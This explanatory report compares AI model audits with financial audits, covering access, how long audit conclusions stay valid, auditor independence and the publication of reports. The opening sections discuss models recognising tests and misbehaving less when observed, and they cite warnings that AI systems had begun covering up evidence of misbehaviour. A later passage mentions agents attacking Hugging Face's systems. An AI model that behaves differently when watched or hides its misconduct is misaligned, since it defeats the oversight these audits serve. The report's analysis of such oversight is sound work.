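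In 2025 a team led by Joe Needham tested whether several models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, meaning that, given one transcript of each type, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92. The same year, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the company's tests of that model, reported that the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated set of tests. Both measurements are more than a year old, and more capable models may well be better at this.

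A model can notice a test and still behave normally, so these figures do not show how often test results are misleading. The size of the problem depends on how much the model's behaviour changes:

observed rate of bad behaviour = q × t + (1 − q) × r

Here q is the share of tests the model recognises, t is how often it misbehaves in those tests, and r is how often it misbehaves when it takes the situation to be real. If q is 80%, t is 0 and r is 5%, the auditor will observe a misbehaviour rate of 1%, a fifth of the rate when the model takes the situation to be real.

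If the auditor knew q, the share of tests that the model recognises as tests, they could correct for it. But the model's written reasoning gives only a minimum for q, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. An auditor who assumed that q was 13% would adjust the observed failure rate of 1% to only 1.15%. Test recognition also weakens a perfect result. If a model misbehaves in none of 3,000 tests but recognises 90% of them, only 300 tests provide evidence about real use, so the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1% instead of 0.1%.

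Auditors can make tests more realistic, for example by starting from records of real work. With white-box access, they can also study how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Anthropic's researchers looked for activity inside Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, suppressed it, and reran some tests. The model misbehaved more often in some of them, which suggests that recognising the tests had improved its scores. This evidence is useful, and an outsider with black-box access could not get it. But suppressing part of a model may also disrupt it in other ways, and researchers cannot be sure they have found all the relevant activity. Apollo Research lists evaluation awareness, the usual name for a model's ability to recognise tests, among the reasons why testing a finished model is not enough.

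An AI model, unlike stock in a warehouse, may change when an auditor examines it. The older audits have only a faint counterpart to this problem. Accountants know that staff may follow a procedure more carefully while an auditor watches, so they also look at records from other days. An AI auditor can likewise review what the model did in real use, but those records may be unreliable if the model could alter them. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended that companies protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

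### Why developers limit access

Developers have serious reasons to keep some of this evidence from outsiders. A model's weights are very expensive to produce, and a thief could steal them from an auditor who has access. Details of training methods could help competitors, and detailed results of biological or cyberattack tests could help criminals. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

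Each auditor with access gives attackers another organisation to target. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

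Confidentiality can also prevent others from checking the auditor's work. A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the passages missing from METR's study of the company's research. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the full report or the omitted information. He accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Financial auditors keep their working papers confidential too, but PCAOB inspectors can read them. Brundage and colleagues include a body similar to the PCAOB in AAL-3, with the right to see unredacted reports and inspect the audit itself.

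Commercial secrecy is the reason for limiting auditors' access that most needs scrutiny, because a developer can use it to hide embarrassing evidence as well as valuable methods. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. For many questions about how a developer trained a model, querying the model is clearly worse than direct access to the code.

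### Secure ways to give access

An auditor can often study confidential material without being able to copy it. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. The developer can enforce this partly by limiting how fast data leaves the system. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If outgoing data is limited to 1 megabyte per second, copying the model would take at least 23 days of continuous transfer, which gives monitoring software plenty of time to detect it. A typical set of test results would take seconds to transfer.

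Auditors can read documents at the company's offices or on monitored laptops. Companies planning a merger need to examine each other's secrets while they are still competitors, so they use "clean teams". These are people who may see the confidential material but take no part in decisions where it could give their own side an unfair advantage. An AI developer could likewise let two members of an audit team read its most sensitive training records and have them report only their findings to the others. The rest of the team would have to trust those two, so it would help if the auditor chose them.

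The same precautions can weaken the audit. If auditors use the developer's laptops, the developer may be able to see which files they open and which tests they run. It could then work out what they suspect, or train the next model on their questions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure test environments that prevent both the developer from observing the tests and the auditor from taking the model.

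Secure enclaves could let an auditor test a model without the developer revealing the model or the auditor revealing the test. An enclave is a protected area of a chip that keeps data encrypted while the chip works on it and can produce a signed record of which program ran. The developer puts in the model, the auditor puts in the test, and each gets only the agreed results. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. An enclave also doesn't show whether the developer put in the model that customers use, so the auditor would still have to compare the two.

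Another proposal is to have an AI system read the most sensitive records and give the auditor a summary. This could work for a question such as how many of 10,000 incident reports mention a failed filter, particularly if the auditor could check a random sample of the originals. It is less suitable when the auditor wants to know whether the developer's models conceal things, unless someone other than the developer built the system that writes the summary.

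## How long an audit's conclusion stays valid

Even with good access and an honest client, an auditor can describe a system only as it was during the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI developer may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Conclusions from financial, cybersecurity and privacy audits usually last longer, mainly because their subject is fixed or changes slowly.

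### What period each audit covers

Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, a financial auditor gives an opinion on the company's position at the balance sheet date and on its results for the period ending on that date. The opinion on internal control covers only the last day of the fiscal year. A SOC 2 Type 2 report covers a past period of several months, and an ISO 27001 certificate lasts three years, with yearly surveillance audits.

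A financial audit covers a period that has ended, so its conclusion doesn't go out of date. If a company had $40 million in the bank on December 31, that is still true in June, even if it has since spent the money. Customers who rely on SOC 2 reports have more of a problem, because they want to know whether a provider is secure now. If they read a report in May for a period that ended in December, no independent auditor has checked the controls for the last five months. Providers often cover those months with a "bridge letter", in which managers state that the controls have not changed materially, but no auditor tests that statement.

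Cloud providers may update their software many times a day, but accountants can still give a useful opinion covering a whole year because they test the rules for making changes, such as requiring a second engineer's approval, and those rules change slowly. Parts of an AI audit can work the same way. For example, an auditor can check whether a safety committee reviewed every model released during the year, however many there were.

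Conclusions about what a model can do, or how well its safeguards work, stay valid for a much shorter time. Within one audit period a developer may replace the model, connect it to new tools, adjust its filters and give it new permissions. Even if the weights stay the same, the developer can change the model's standing instructions, the sources it searches, or the rules that send some users to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift.

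Suppose a developer makes ten such changes a week, and each has an independent 1% chance of making a safety conclusion wrong. The chance that the conclusion still holds after n changes is 0.99^n, which is 45% after eight weeks, 7% after six months and about 0.5% after a year. If the chance per change were only 0.01%, the conclusion would have a 95% chance of lasting the year. Nobody has measured the true chance per change, so it is hard to say how often audits should take place.

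### Yearly, half-yearly and event-triggered audits

The Illinois General Assembly chose a yearly audit but did not specify the period each audit must cover, so one auditor might examine a full year and another a single month.

Suppose an auditor examines all of 2028 and finishes the report on March 31, 2029, and the developer publishes it 30 days later. If the next audit follows the same timetable, readers will rely on this one until the end of April 2030, when its newest evidence will be 16 months old. A conclusion can also go out of date much sooner. If an auditor had approved OpenAI's containment of its research models in August 2026, that conclusion would have been out of date by October 1, because by then the company had cut off its frontier training from the internet.

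Some events require a developer in Illinois to disclose more, but none requires an early audit. The developer must publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, though it describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. It must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours. Theft of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury.

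The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would keep the compliance audit yearly but make the adequacy assessments more frequent. The IVO would have to report at least every six months, and would decide how often based on the nature, severity and evolution of the risks. It would have to state the period each report covers. If the IVO took a month to write its report and the developer published it 30 days later, the evidence would be at most eight months old when the next report replaced it.

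The bill would also let the Under Secretary order a review at any time, for example to reproduce an IVO's findings or check that the developer had made the recommended corrections. If the IVO determined that new information, new capabilities or material changes to a model had made an earlier favourable finding "no longer valid", it would have seven days to submit a supplemental report. The developer would then have seven days to respond, and the IVO another seven to judge the response. An IVO would lose its licence if advances in technology made its methods obsolete.

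However, the seven days for a supplemental report would run from the IVO's determination, not from the change. Section 5 would give the IVO access on request but does not expressly require the developer to announce changes, so the IVO would have to look for them. The developer would have to publish the regular assessment reports but not the supplemental ones. Those would go to the Under Secretary and any state attorneys general who had opted in, so the public might go on relying on a finding that the IVO had already withdrawn.

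A review after an incident also depends on records made at the time. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, called the bill a meaningful step forward but argued that oversight begins too late without such records. An auditor investigating an incident needs to know which tools and filters the model had on the day it happened. A developer that overwrites its old settings may be unable to provide this information.

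### Conclusions that lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions on which a conclusion depends, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how users reach the model. Auditors would also define which changes are large enough to require a new review. After such a change, the conclusion would automatically lapse or drop to a lower grade until the auditor had reviewed the change. Similarly, an aviation organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its certificate. A simpler alternative is to give each conclusion an expiry date.

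Under the proposal, auditors would also check more often the things that change faster. They would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they happened, and use software to watch continuously for changes in a model's behaviour and settings.

The main difficulty is deciding which changes are material, meaning large enough to require a new audit. Financial auditors can set a sum of money as the threshold, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change in a model's capabilities should trigger a new review. If correcting a spelling mistake in the model's instructions voided the audit, the developer would almost never have a valid one. If only a new model version voided it, the developer could loosen every filter and the audit would still count as valid. The developer could also divide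 a large change into small ones, as a dishonest manager splits a payment to stay below the approval limit. To prevent this, the auditor can compare the current system with the one they audited rather than with the previous week's version.

Badly written conditions could also discourage safety improvements. If any change to a filter voids the audit's conclusion, a developer has a reason not to improve a weak filter. Requiring the filter to be "at least as strict as" the tested one avoids this problem.

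### An audit with four conditions

Suppose an auditor reports on a chatbot on April 30 and states four conditions:

- The model is version 3.2.
- Its tools are web search and a program that runs code without an internet connection.
- Its misuse filter blocks every request that it rates at 70 or more on a 100-point scale of danger.
- Its users are 2,000 business customers whose identities the developer has checked.

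On May 12 the developer lets the model's code connect to the internet. On May 27, after complaints about false alarms, it raises the filter's cut-off from 70 to 80. On June 20 it opens the chatbot to the public. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

| Part of the conclusion | Conditions it depends on | Effect of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Without tools, the model solved none of 40 hard laboratory problems | Model version | Still valid |
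| With its tools, the model could not break into a simulated company network | Model version, tools | Lapses on May 12 |
| The filter blocked all 3,000 dangerous test requests | Safeguard settings | Lapses on May 27 |
| The risk of serious misuse is low | All four | Lapses on May 12, and the two later changes would each have voided it too |
| Staff followed the release procedure in April | None, since it concerns a past event | Still valid |

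When a conclusion lapses, the auditor's evidence no longer covers the chatbot, but the chatbot has not necessarily become dangerous. The auditor can update some findings quickly. If they kept the filter's ratings of the 3,000 test requests, they can count how many fell between 70 and 80. If 45 did, the new setting lets through 1.5% of such requests, and the auditor can correct the finding the same afternoon. For the break-in test, the auditor has to do new work with a simulated internet connection, which might take two weeks.

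The change of users affects the risk even though the model and its tools stay the same. The developer could ban a business customer who misused the chatbot, but a banned member of the public can open another account. The model may also treat the new users differently. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. The models' behaviour changed only slightly on average, but they tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company.

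Checking each change separately could miss their combined effect. An auditor who reviewed the internet connection in May would have tested it with the stricter filter and known customers. After June 20, anonymous users can use the connection with a looser filter. The auditor therefore needs to retest the whole system after the last change.

### What financial auditors do about later events

Financial auditors also have duties that continue after the period ends. The PCAOB's *AS 2801* requires managers and the auditor to consider events between the balance sheet date and the release of the accounts. If a customer that was already failing in December goes bankrupt in February, the company has to adjust its December accounts, because the customer's debt was worth less than the company had assumed. If a fire in February ruins a customer that was healthy in December, the company leaves the December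 figure unchanged, though it may have to disclose the loss.

The PCAOB's *AS 2905* applies after an auditor issues a report. An auditor who learns of facts that may have existed at the report's date, and might have affected it, must investigate. If the facts are serious and people are still relying on the report, the auditor must ask the company to tell them. If the company refuses, the auditor must tell regulators and known users not to rely on the report. But the auditor has no duty to keep searching for such facts. The PCAOB has a project to consider updating AS 2905.

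In the chatbot example, this second rule would apply if somebody discovered in June that the filter had been off for a week in April, during the auditor's testing. It would not apply to the three later changes, because the report was correct when the auditor signed it. Brundage and colleagues' proposal goes further than the accounting rule, because even a correct conclusion would lapse when circumstances change. An IVO's supplemental reports under the bill could cover both newly discovered problems and later changes.

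### The costs of continuous monitoring

If an audit's conclusion holds only under certain conditions, someone has to monitor those conditions. An auditor can monitor the model version with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from all the model's weights. The code changes if anyone alters a single weight, and the auditor can check it every day without seeing the weights. The fingerprint doesn't show whether a change matters, and it doesn't cover tools or users. For other information, Brundage and colleagues suggest a data diode, a device that lets agreed data leave the developer's servers but cannot carry commands in.

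They also suggest placing auditors inside the company, as US regulators do at nuclear plants and the largest banks, though critics worry that such auditors would become too close to the staff. Both methods require ongoing access, which thieves could target at any time and which takes up the developer's time.

Automated checks also produce false alarms. If the auditor's software runs 200 checks a day and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will raise about 730 a year. Someone has to investigate every alarm or risk missing a real problem. Less sensitive checks would raise fewer false alarms but miss more small changes. More data does not necessarily help either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none.

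Another objection is that the auditor can become one of the developer's controls. Suppose the auditor's software detects one night that a filter is off and alerts the developer, which turns it back on. After a few such alerts, the developer may stop making its own checks at night. When the auditor next assesses the developer's monitoring, they will partly be assessing their own work.

Financial auditors ask whether a company's controls would have caught an error without the auditor's help. An AI auditor could do the same by recording who noticed each fault first. If the developer found 17 of 20 faults before hearing from the auditor, the auditor could report that figure and still report the other three faults immediately.

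Continuous monitoring may also lead auditors to focus on whatever is easiest to automate. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily end up examining what is easiest to inspect instead of what matters most for risk. Software can check every hour that a filter is running, but it can't easily determine whether the safety committee read and understood the test results before it voted, or whether the company has overlooked a threat.

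## Who may audit, who pays and who controls the report

An auditor who works inside a company for years may become reluctant to criticise it, especially if the company also pays for the work. Financial auditors have long faced this problem, and governments have written detailed rules about who may audit and on what terms. AI auditors have few such rules, and in 2026 they mostly negotiated their access, independence and right to publish with the developers they audited.

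### Licences, inspections and limits on consulting

In the United States, only a licensed accounting firm can give an opinion on a listed company's accounts. Its certified public accountants have passed a national exam and gained supervised experience, and a state board can take away their licences for poor work. A firm that audits listed companies must also register with the PCAOB, which inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. The inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, usually riskier ones, and check whether the auditors gathered enough evidence. They found too little evidence in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. In those cases, the auditors had signed opinions that their evidence did not fully support, though the accounts were not necessarily wrong.

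The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors of listed companies from keeping a client's books, designing its financial systems and selling it several other kinds of consulting. A committee of the client's independent directors hires the auditor and sets the fee, so the managers who prepare the accounts do not choose who checks them. The partner in charge of the audit must hand over to a colleague after five years. SEC rules also forbid auditors from owning shares in a client, charging a fee that depends on the result, or having significant business relationships with the client. Close personal relationships can also break the rules. In 2016 Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle SEC charges that two of its partners had become too close to clients, including one who was romantically involved with a client's chief accounting officer.

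Security audits have lighter versions of these rules. Accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports must have another firm peer-review the quality of their work every three years. National accreditation bodies assess the firms that certify companies under ISO 27001, and sometimes watch them at work. A certifier may not sell advice on management systems, and anyone who has advised a company on its system must wait two years before helping to audit it.

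### Enron and Wirecard

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act largely because of Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in a network of partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts for years. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client, noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. In March, Andersen removed one of its accounting experts from the Enron work after Enron complained about him. He had objected to some of Enron's methods.

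Andersen's staff also had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters, much as some AI evaluators now have offices at AI developers. In January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that a peer review by its competitor Deloitte had found its quality controls sound. A jury convicted Andersen that June of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing.

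The advocacy group Transparency Coalition argues that accounting firms put their reputations on the line when they sign, and cites Andersen's collapse as an example, in Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. But Andersen's partners faced that risk in February 2001 and kept the client anyway. A simple calculation shows how they could have found this attractive. Suppose a client brings in $5 million a year in profit and would probably stay for ten years. If refusing to approve its accounts carries a 50% chance of losing the client, refusal costs

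50% × 10 × $5 million = $25 million

on average. If approving the accounts carries a 2% chance of a scandal that costs the firm $500 million, approval costs only $10 million. Limits on consulting make the client less valuable, and inspections make it more likely that someone will catch a bad audit. If the chance of a scandal rose to 6%, approval would cost $30 million, and the firm would do better to refuse. An AI auditor may have only half a dozen possible clients among frontier developers, so losing one could cost it a large share of its income.

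Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020, long after these reforms. It admitted that €1.9 billion supposedly held in the Philippines probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of directly asking a Singapore bank about large sums Wirecard claimed to hold there. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other organisations of public interest.

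The accounting firm KPMG helped expose the fraud, although Wirecard was paying it too. Wirecard's supervisory board had hired KPMG to investigate allegations in the press, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not confirm that the money existed. So an auditor can report unwelcome findings about a paying client. But KPMG had a specific accusation to check, and journalists and investors were waiting for its answer, which is seldom true of a yearly audit.

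An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence that payment matters. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly selected about half of 473 factories, where they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In results published in 2013, these auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the economists changed selection, payment and checking together, nobody can tell how much each change contributed. A government could copy all three for AI audits by charging developers a fee, assigning the auditors itself and having a second team rerun some of the tests.

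### State rules for AI auditors

The Illinois Act lets the developer choose its auditor. According to Cooley, the auditor must have appropriate expertise and none of the conflicts of interest that the Act specifies. But the state has no equivalent of the PCAOB to inspect the audits, so the attorney general would probably learn about a poor one only from an obvious error or a later incident.

California has started to build such institutions. Transparency Coalition, which testified at hearings on the California bills, reports that the state enacted two related measures in 2026. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency is to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for IVOs. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and prohibits unregistered auditors from offering or conducting AI audits. A registry makes auditors easier to find and gives the state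 a way to exclude them. How well it screens out incompetent auditors will depend on the registration requirements and on whether anyone checks the auditors' work afterwards.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 requires a legislative commission on technology and science to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend a law. Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned.

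California requires AI auditors to register but does not require frontier developers to hire one, while Illinois requires the audit but does not license the auditor. The six signatories of the White House accord are also due to hire external auditors by December 31, but Desai points out that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

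### Licensing under the FRONTIER Act bill

The FRONTIER Act bill has separate rules for outside auditors, who check compliance, and IVOs, which judge whether safety measures are adequate. Compliance auditors would not need a licence. Under the text received by the U.S. House of Representatives, neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would need demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The bill does not require auditors to rotate, and it does not expressly limit consulting. A firm might therefore help write a developer's framework and then audit compliance with it, unless regulators decided that the consulting contract was a "financial interest".

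To get a licence, an IVO would have to convince the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security that it was independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary's regulations would have to cover conflicts of interest and require IVOs to report their funding sources and audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. An IVO could subcontract part of an assessment to specialists but would remain responsible for all of it. The official who signed each report would certify that the IVO had no conflicts of interest and that the report left out nothing material.

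The developer would still choose its IVO, and would presumably pay it, so it could look for the most lenient one. The Under Secretary could discourage this by ordering an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent and whether there were enough of them. A developer would not have to hire an IVO until at least a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one with room for a client.

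### How an IVO could lose its licence

One clause would hold IVOs unusually responsible for outcomes. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on finding that a model the IVO had verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. To keep its licence, the IVO would have to show that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure happened because the developer did not carry out the remedy, not because the IVO's own work was deficient.

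Suppose an IVO tests a misuse filter in March with the best methods available and reports that it is adequate. In June a student discovers a new kind of jailbreak that gets past the filter every time. The Under Secretary could find that the model's protections had been inadequate all along, even if nobody had used the jailbreak to cause harm. The IVO could not use the exception, because it had not reported the flaw, even if no competent tester would have found it in March. The IVO could keep its licence if it had reported the weakness and recommended a second filter that would have stopped the jailbreak, and the developer had refused to add one.

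Regulators and courts usually judge financial auditors by their work. They ask whether the auditor followed the standards and gathered enough evidence, and an auditor who did both can defend an opinion that turned out to be wrong. The bill's clause has no exception for careful work. If an IVO assesses five developers twice a year for two years, it will write 20 reports. If each has an independent 2% chance of approving protections that later prove inadequate, the chance of at least one such mistake is

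1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

The clause gives an IVO good reason to search hard for faults rather than please the developer. It could also encourage IVOs to list so many minor warnings that readers struggle to find the serious ones. The exception limits this tactic somewhat, because a vague recommendation to "improve testing" would probably not count as an adequate remedy. A better rule might let an IVO keep its licence if it showed that other competent assessors would have reached the same conclusion from the evidence available.

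Officials may also hesitate to use the clause if there are few IVOs. In 2005 American prosecutors let KPMG pay $456 million and avoid a trial over illegal tax shelters. Many observers thought the prosecutors were reluctant to destroy another large accounting firm so soon after Andersen's collapse. If only two IVOs could assess frontier developers, revoking one licence might leave several developers without an assessor for months.

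### Who can sue the auditor

Companies, investors and regulators can take action against a financial auditor. In 2018 a federal judge ordered PricewaterhouseCoopers to pay $625 million for negligently missing a fraud that helped destroy Colonial Bank in Alabama. The firm later settled for $335 million. The SEC can ban individual accountants from auditing listed companies, and the PCAOB can fine them.

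By contrast, the bill would protect a licensed IVO from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had acted consistently with its legal duties and the Under Secretary's guidance could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct. The bill also forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but section 5 sets fines only for developers.

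Without some protection from liability, an IVO could face claims far larger than any insurer would cover, and careful firms might refuse the work. But a complete shield against negligence claims would prevent victims from recovering damages from the IVO and give it less reason to be thorough. A cap on damages would preserve some of that incentive. The bill instead relies mainly on the threat of losing the licence, which may explain why its rules for revoking licences are so strict.

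### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

While legislators work on these rules, developers have made their own arrangements. Anthropic said in October that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes, the six METR employees at Anthropic can use internal tools with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in categories agreed in advance, and it decides which passages fall into those categories.

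This gives METR more control than it had over its review of Anthropic's argument about misalignment, published the same month. Anthropic could have vetoed that review. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed began before the October announcement. Anthropic had broader rights to redact that study, but METR kept the right to disclose whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

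In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Even a short delay can matter, because a finding about a model may be out of date within weeks.

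Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot remove them. The blogger SE Gyges argues that METR has too few staff to be a meaningful check on Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). METR is more open than bank examiners, because it publishes its reports, while theirs are confidential by law.

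Gyges also doubts that METR would meet the independence rules for accountants, and quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. An accounting firm would have to examine such ties person by person and might have to take some people off the job. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, but the conflict remains. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

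METR has more financial independence than most auditors. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it does not need fees from the companies it studies. But donors have their own views, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much of the research on AI risk. Those ties might make an evaluator too willing to find danger, while friendships with a developer's staff might make it too lenient, and the two biases do not reliably cancel out.

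Anthropic has a more conventional arrangement with its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic is paying for the evaluation, and acknowledged when it named Faculty in September that such work should not be funded this way. Accenture and Anthropic also have a partnership, announced in December 2025, to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. An accounting firm with such a partnership would probably break the SEC's rule on business relationships if it audited Anthropic's accounts. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of December 15, 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

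### The negotiations over publication

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control by the company. OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. The same month, a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for placing evaluators inside the two companies (The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026)).

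In private talks, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies worried that evaluators working on their premises could take trade secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator placed at one company from working at another at the same time. Both companies still wanted strict control on October 5, though one of the sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8 (Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

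Anthropic replied that this account did not describe all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications. A new evaluator needs Anthropic's approval for its reports until the evaluator knows the models better. Stan reports that OpenAI denied wanting a say over the full text. OpenAI normally removes confidential details, and evaluators can disclose when the cuts are large.

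Anthropic has a reasonable case for reviewing a newcomer's report, since an evaluator unfamiliar with its systems could easily misread a test. But it could correct such errors by commenting on a draft. The right to approve a report also lets the company block correct findings, and new evaluators are in the weakest position to object.

Accounts of the contracts also differ. Stan writes that, according to a contract Reuters saw, developers already let evaluators publish confidential details without consent. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that the documents show some contracts forbid this.

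An August investigation by METR and Redwood Research shows how such terms can work. They examined how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and could read more than a thousand logs of what the agents did. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their report. After OpenAI commented on a draft, the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, but they said they had left out nothing else relevant to their conclusions without noting it in the report. According to Radar Digital, they also praised the access OpenAI had given them.

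Financial auditors also show drafts to their clients, who may point out mistakes. But auditing standards fix most of the wording of an audit opinion, so the client can negotiate little about its tone or emphasis. An AI evaluator writes a long report in its own words, and a company can soften it without removing any facts. Evaluators could address this by publishing the company's comments alongside the final report, or by keeping the first draft for a regulator to inspect.

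### Who gets to read the report

The public can read a financial auditor's whole opinion but not the working papers behind it. AI audit reports contain more of the evidence, so companies have more to redact. The table compares the main kinds of report, including those that the Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act bill would produce.

| Report | Who gets the full version | What the public gets | Who can withhold material |
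|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion on a listed company's accounts | Everyone | The whole opinion | Nobody |
| SOC 2 report | Customers and others whom the company chooses | Usually only the news that a report exists | The company |
| Illinois compliance audit | The auditor and the developer | A summary and a redacted copy within 30 days | The developer |
| IVO assessment under the bill | The IVO, the developer and the Under Secretary | A summary and a redacted copy within 30 days | The developer, but the Under Secretary can review its redactions |
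| METR's assessments inside Anthropic | METR and Anthropic | METR's published findings | Anthropic, within agreed categories |
| Embedded assessments at OpenAI | The assessor and OpenAI | The assessor's published findings | OpenAI |

A SOC 2 report can be confidential because the customers who rely on it can ask for a copy. Most of the people who would suffer from an AI catastrophe are not the developer's customers, so nobody can identify them in advance and send them the report. They depend on what the developer publishes and on officials who can read the unpublished parts.

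Under the bill, a developer could redact an IVO's report only as far as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, security, public safety or personal privacy, and would have to explain its redactions. Federal or participating state officials who thought a redaction too broad could ask the Under Secretary to review it within 30 days. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives no outside party this role. A company's trade secrets often overlap with the evidence about its risks, as one person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters, so someone other than the company needs to be able to settle these disputes.

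The bill is less clear about compliance audits. One provision requires the developer to send the Under Secretary a redacted report, while another requires an unredacted copy of anything the developer publishes with redactions. If officials received only the redacted version, they could not check whether the developer had used redactions to hide a broken promise.

### Legal exposure from audit findings

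A developer's lawyers may worry more about a report's use in court than about trade secrets. Cooley warns that findings about unresolved risks, or about gaps between a company's policies and its practices, may be used in enforcement or litigation. For example, if an auditor reports in March that a filter is weak and someone exploits the weakness in July, the report shows that the developer had known about the danger for four months.

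Cooley also sees advantages for developers. An audit can reveal a problem before it leads to a lawsuit, and can help a company show that it complied with the law. A developer that repaired the filter in April would benefit from having a dated report and a record of the repair.

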